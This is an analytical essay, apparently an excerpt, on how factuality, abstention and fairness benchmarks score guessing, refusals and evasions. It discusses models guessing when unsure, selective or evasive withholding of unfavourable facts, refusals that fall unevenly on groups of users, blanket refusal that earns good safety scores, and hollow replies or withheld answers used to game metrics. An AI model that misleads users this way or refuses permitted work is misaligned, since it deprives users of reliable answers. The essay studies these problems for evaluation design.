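Kalai and colleagues then checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing a falsehood. They conclude that adding more tests to measure false answers won't solve the problem while the best-known tests reward guessing. They want those tests to state a confidence threshold in the instructions and penalize wrong answers to match.

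Stating the threshold is important because the best strategy depends on it. A cautious model will do well if the hidden penalty for a wrong answer is 9 and badly if it is 0. When the instructions include the threshold, a model can adjust, and an evaluator can check whether it does by comparing its answers at several thresholds. Kalai and colleagues give a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75 percent, but their formula gives 3.

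The mathematical argument is sound, but it shows only what a model should do to maximise its score. The further claim, that developers tune models to these scores and so teach them to guess, is plausible but harder to establish. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories. Their rule treats a date one day off the same as a date a century off, and it has no obvious place for a reply that hedges or leaves out details.

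### How three benchmarks treat abstention

#### SimpleQA

OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark has 4,326 short factual questions. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used a ChatGPT model to grade each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. An evasion counts as not attempted if it doesn't contradict the right answer, so it gets the same grade as an honest "I don't know".

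Their main score, the F-score, is the harmonic mean of two percentages: the share of all questions that the model answered correctly, and the share of attempted questions that it answered correctly. The harmonic mean is a kind of average that stays low if either number is low. It simplifies to:

F-score = 2 × correct ÷ (all questions + attempted questions)

Answering one more question raises a model's expected F-score whenever the chance of being right is more than half its current F-score. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4 percent, so it would have gained by guessing whenever it was more than about 19 percent sure. A model with a lower F-score would have gained from guessing when it was even less sure. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score can reward guessing and suggest a fixed penalty for wrong answers as an alternative.

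That alternative would have changed the ranking of two of their models.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2 percent | 60.8 percent | 1.0 percent | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 percent | 36.1 percent | 35.0 percent | 35.0 | −7.2 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes out ahead at any threshold above about 27 percent. Both models are from 2024 and neither result describes current assistants.

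In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) criticised the original questions for incorrect answers, repetition and a narrow range of subjects. For example, 119 questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded. They cut the set to 1,000 questions but kept the F-score. They also found that the automatic grader scored evasive replies inconsistently, such as one saying that a character in *Severance* had worked in a department for "a very long time" when the question asked for the number of years.

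Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on the revised test rose from 54.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. But accuracy depends partly on how often a model guesses. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82 percent of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64 percent, compared with 2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

On August 27, 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. The models it retested had declined 15 percent of questions on average, and with the new instruction they declined under 1 percent. The change makes the comparison of what models know fairer and follows the advice to state the threshold, which is zero here. But the new scores don't measure how often a model would guess when a user needs a reliable answer.

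#### AA-Omniscience

The research firm Artificial Analysis uses a penalty of 1, which corresponds to a threshold of 50 percent. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) gave 36 models 6,000 difficult questions about subjects such as law, health and software, without web search, and told them to answer only if confident. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with partly correct answers and abstentions counting as 0.

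In November 2025, only three models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8, although Grok 4 and GPT-5 had answered more questions correctly. A model that abstained from every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that even the most cautious model attempted 42 percent of the questions.

Always abstaining would be a much worse strategy now. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, revised in October 2026 to remove questions most models could answer, lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54 points, Claude Opus 5.5 second with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 third with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68 percent, so it must have answered about 22 percent of the questions wrong. Gemini's published figures imply about 59 percent right and 5 percent wrong. Gemini therefore ranks above Claude Fable 5.1 at any threshold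 above roughly 35 percent, but below it on accuracy alone.

Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of questions a model got wrong out of those it didn't get fully right. This measure is easier to do well on by abstaining, because a model that declines nearly every question can get a low rate while being of little use. In an earlier 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1 percent.

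#### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models abstain when a question has no definite answer. It combines 20 sets of questions, including ones with false premises, missing details and unknown answers. One question is how much of a drug to give a dog at a dose of 5 mg per kilogram, with no mention of the dog's weight.

The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Two models that had received extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24 percent less, on average, than the versions without it. In some cases, their reasoning included doubts but their final answer was definite. These models are now old, so the test needs repeating on current ones. In a check against human labels, the LLM judge made errors in about 12 percent of cases.

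A model that never answered anything would have perfect recall, so Kirichenko and colleagues also measured precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate. They focused on recall because precision was generally high. That was reasonable for those models, but publishing only recall would give developers a reason to train models to abstain more often on questions that have answers.

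### When the assistant knows the answer

All these scores suit an assistant that abstains because it doesn't know the answer. The penalty rule gives such an abstention 0 points because a guess would have scored less on average. If the assistant does know the answer, abstaining deprives the user of something valuable. At a threshold of 50 percent, an answer that is 95 percent likely to be right has an expected score of 0.9, compared with 0 for abstaining.

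An evaluator can estimate what is lost when a model declines questions by asking them again with an instruction to guess, as Epoch AI does.

| Result when told to guess | Right | Wrong | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacked most of the answers | 8 | 32 | −24 |
| The model had most of the answers | 36 | 4 | +32 |

In the upper row, abstaining spared the user many wrong answers and gained 24 points. In the lower row, it lost the user 32 points. The model would get 0 for these questions in both cases under a standard score.

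An instruction to guess may not overcome a refusal caused by a policy or filter. The evaluator could instead reword the question, change the language or vary the description of the user. Claude 3 Opus, for instance, answered some questions for users described as highly educated but declined them for users described as less educated. If none of this works, the evaluator can report that the cause is unknown and give the penalty for abstaining as a range.

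The penalty for abstaining should also reflect how selectively the assistant withholds facts, because abstentions scattered at random cause no distortion on average. In the earlier example of party B, declining 20 questions about unfavourable facts made the party's unfavourable share look 15 points too low. False, favourable answers to those questions would have made it look 20 points too low, so each abstention distorted the user's picture three-quarters as much as a falsehood would have.

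This is a reason to penalize selective abstentions much more than scattered ones, even on the same questions. NewsGuard's break-even penalty of 0.55 lies between these two cases, so how the chatbots should be judged depends partly on which claims they avoided in 2024.

An evasion should score somewhat lower than an open refusal that withholds the same fact, because users are less likely to notice that they need to look elsewhere. People in experiments preferred vague replies to bare refusals, so an evaluator who relied on satisfaction ratings would tend to score evasions higher.

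### The same refusal in safety and fairness tests

A refusal can count as a success, a failure or nothing at all, depending on the purpose of the test.

| Test | Request | Usual treatment of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Instructions for making a weapon | Success |
| Excessive refusal | A harmless question that sounds dangerous | Failure |
| Accuracy | A factual question | Same as a wrong answer |
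| Accuracy with a penalty | A factual question | Better than a wrong answer |
| Bias in the wording of replies | Advice about a person from a particular group | Unbiased, or excluded |

Safety tests rightly reward refusing a request for a weapon, but a model can earn a perfect score by refusing everything, so the result means little without a matching test of harmless requests. Even the two tests together can miss uneven treatment. Kashif and colleagues point out that safety tests measure whether a refusal was warranted, while a bias audit must measure whether refusals fall more heavily on one group.

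Fairness tests can make a refusal look like good behaviour. AbstentionBench includes BBQ, a test of whether models rely on stereotypes. Suppose a passage mentions a Muslim and a Christian near a stolen bicycle, and a model is asked who took it. The model should reply that there isn't enough information, unless it is given a second version of the passage that identifies the thief. A fairness test needs both versions, because a model that refuses every question mentioning religion could do well on the first, where a refusal resembles the right reply, but would fail the second.

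Tests for biased wording have no such second version, so a model can seem less biased against a group because it refuses more requests about that group. Kashif and colleagues found this with Llama 3.1 8B. They cite Rom Himelstein and colleagues, who make a similar criticism of question-and-answer fairness tests.

### What one total hides

Suppose an evaluator asks two assistants 100 questions in English and the same 100 in Thai. Each assistant gets 140 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 40. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, both score 120 out of 200, or 60 percent.

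| Assistant and language | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant X, English | 70 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Assistant X, Thai | 70 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Assistant Y, English | 88 | 12 | 0 | 76 |
| Assistant Y, Thai | 52 | 8 | 40 | 44 |

A Thai speaker should prefer assistant X and an English speaker should prefer assistant Y, but the assistants' total scores don't show this. Both assistants have the same numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so any rule that adds up points for individual replies will produce a tie, whatever the penalty.

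Something similar happened in real tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. A separate system screened prompts for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, and kept the ones it flagged from reaching the model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a company that tests language models, published two sets of scores, one with the older Claude Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and one with refusals counted as failures. The overall score barely changed, from 75.14 to 74.92 percent. But on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the score fell from 93.18 to 55.56 percent and the model's rank from 2nd to 94th.

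Claude Fable 5.1 showed the same pattern that September. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that counting refusals as failures lowered the model's overall index from 67.87 to 66.85 percent. On SRE Bench, a technical test where backup models had helped with 195 of 262 tasks, the same change lowered the score from 22.90 to 10.69 percent. Someone choosing an assistant for that kind of work would see almost no sign of the problem in the overall index.

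Evaluators handled these refusals differently. Artificial Analysis included the backup model's answers in a single score for Claude Fable 5, so its score shows what users with the backup switched on would receive. Vals AI's lower score shows what users without it would receive. Both scores are useful, but neither measures Claude Fable 5's own knowledge, because a high score may include another model's answers and a low one may be due to the screening system.

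### Group scores and how to game them

An evaluator could show the difference between assistants X and Y in several ways. The table applies each to the example, with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers.

| Method | Assistant X | Assistant Y |
|---|---|---|
| Score for each language | 60 in English, 60 in Thai | 76 in English, 44 in Thai |
| Average minus the full gap | 60 | 28 |
| Average minus half the gap | 60 | 44 |
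| Worst language's score | 60 | 44 |
| Separate abstention rates | 20 percent in each | 0 percent in English, 40 percent in Thai |

Scores by group are the easiest to understand, and each user can look up the one that applies to them. However, the choice of groups can hide poor results. A developer could report "Asian languages" as one group and hide a poor result in Thai behind a good one in Japanese. Even separate scores for each language would miss an assistant that declines 20 percent of questions in both languages but always chooses the ones with unfavourable answers. The evaluator should therefore divide the questions by whether the correct answer is favourable or unfavourable, as well as by language, party or user.

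**A gap penalty** subtracts some multiple of the difference between the groups' scores from their average. This can raise an assistant's score when its answers get worse. If the developer of assistant Y made it decline 32 English questions that it would have answered correctly, its English score would fall from 76 to 44, the same as its Thai score. Its average would fall from 60 to 44, but with the full gap subtracted, its final score would rise from 28 to 44, even though Thai speakers would gain nothing.

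If an evaluator takes the average score of two equal-sized groups and subtracts a fraction of the gap between them, that fraction should be at most one half. Lowering the better group's score by 2 points lowers the average by 1 point and the gap by 2. If the evaluator subtracts more than half the gap, this change raises the final score, so the developer gains by withholding answers from the better group. Subtracting exactly half the gap gives the worse group's score. If the evaluator looks only at the gap, an assistant that refuses everyone equally gets a perfect score.

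**A worst-group score** avoids that problem, because making the better group worse can't raise it. A developer has to improve the answers for the group that does worst, but has no incentive to help anyone else. If assistant Y also worked in French, its French score could fall from 90 to 45 without changing the result. A developer could also raise the score by turning Thai abstentions into guesses if the penalty for wrong answers is too low.

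When there are many groups, chance can also make the worst score misleadingly low. Suppose an assistant has a 70 percent chance of answering any question correctly in each of 20 languages, and the evaluator asks 100 questions in each. The lowest of the 20 scores will typically be around 61 percent, even though the assistant is equally accurate in every language. An evaluator can reduce this error by asking more questions, and should publish a margin of error with the worst score.

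**Separate reporting** gives the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for each group, with refusals and evasions listed individually. Readers can apply their own penalty, and better accuracy elsewhere can't offset a high abstention rate. But it gives no overall ranking, so companies can advertise whichever figure makes them look best. They can also lower their reported abstention rate by replacing refusals with long, empty replies that a careless judge counts as answers. For documented facts, an evaluator can prevent this by checking whether each reply contains the requested fact.

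Separate reporting is the best basis for an audit of uneven refusal because the other scores can be calculated from it. If a ranking needs a single number, the worst group's score is safer than a large penalty for gaps between groups, as long as wrong answers are penalized and the groups are large enough. With either approach, auditors still need to check whether the assistant could have correctly answered the questions it evaded.

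Developers can also train for the particular questions and groups in any published test. Keeping some questions private makes this harder. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on public and private questions and found an average difference of 0.2 points, so there was little sign that developers had trained for the public ones. An evaluator of uneven refusal could likewise compare results for the languages, parties and user descriptions it had announced with results for ones it had not.
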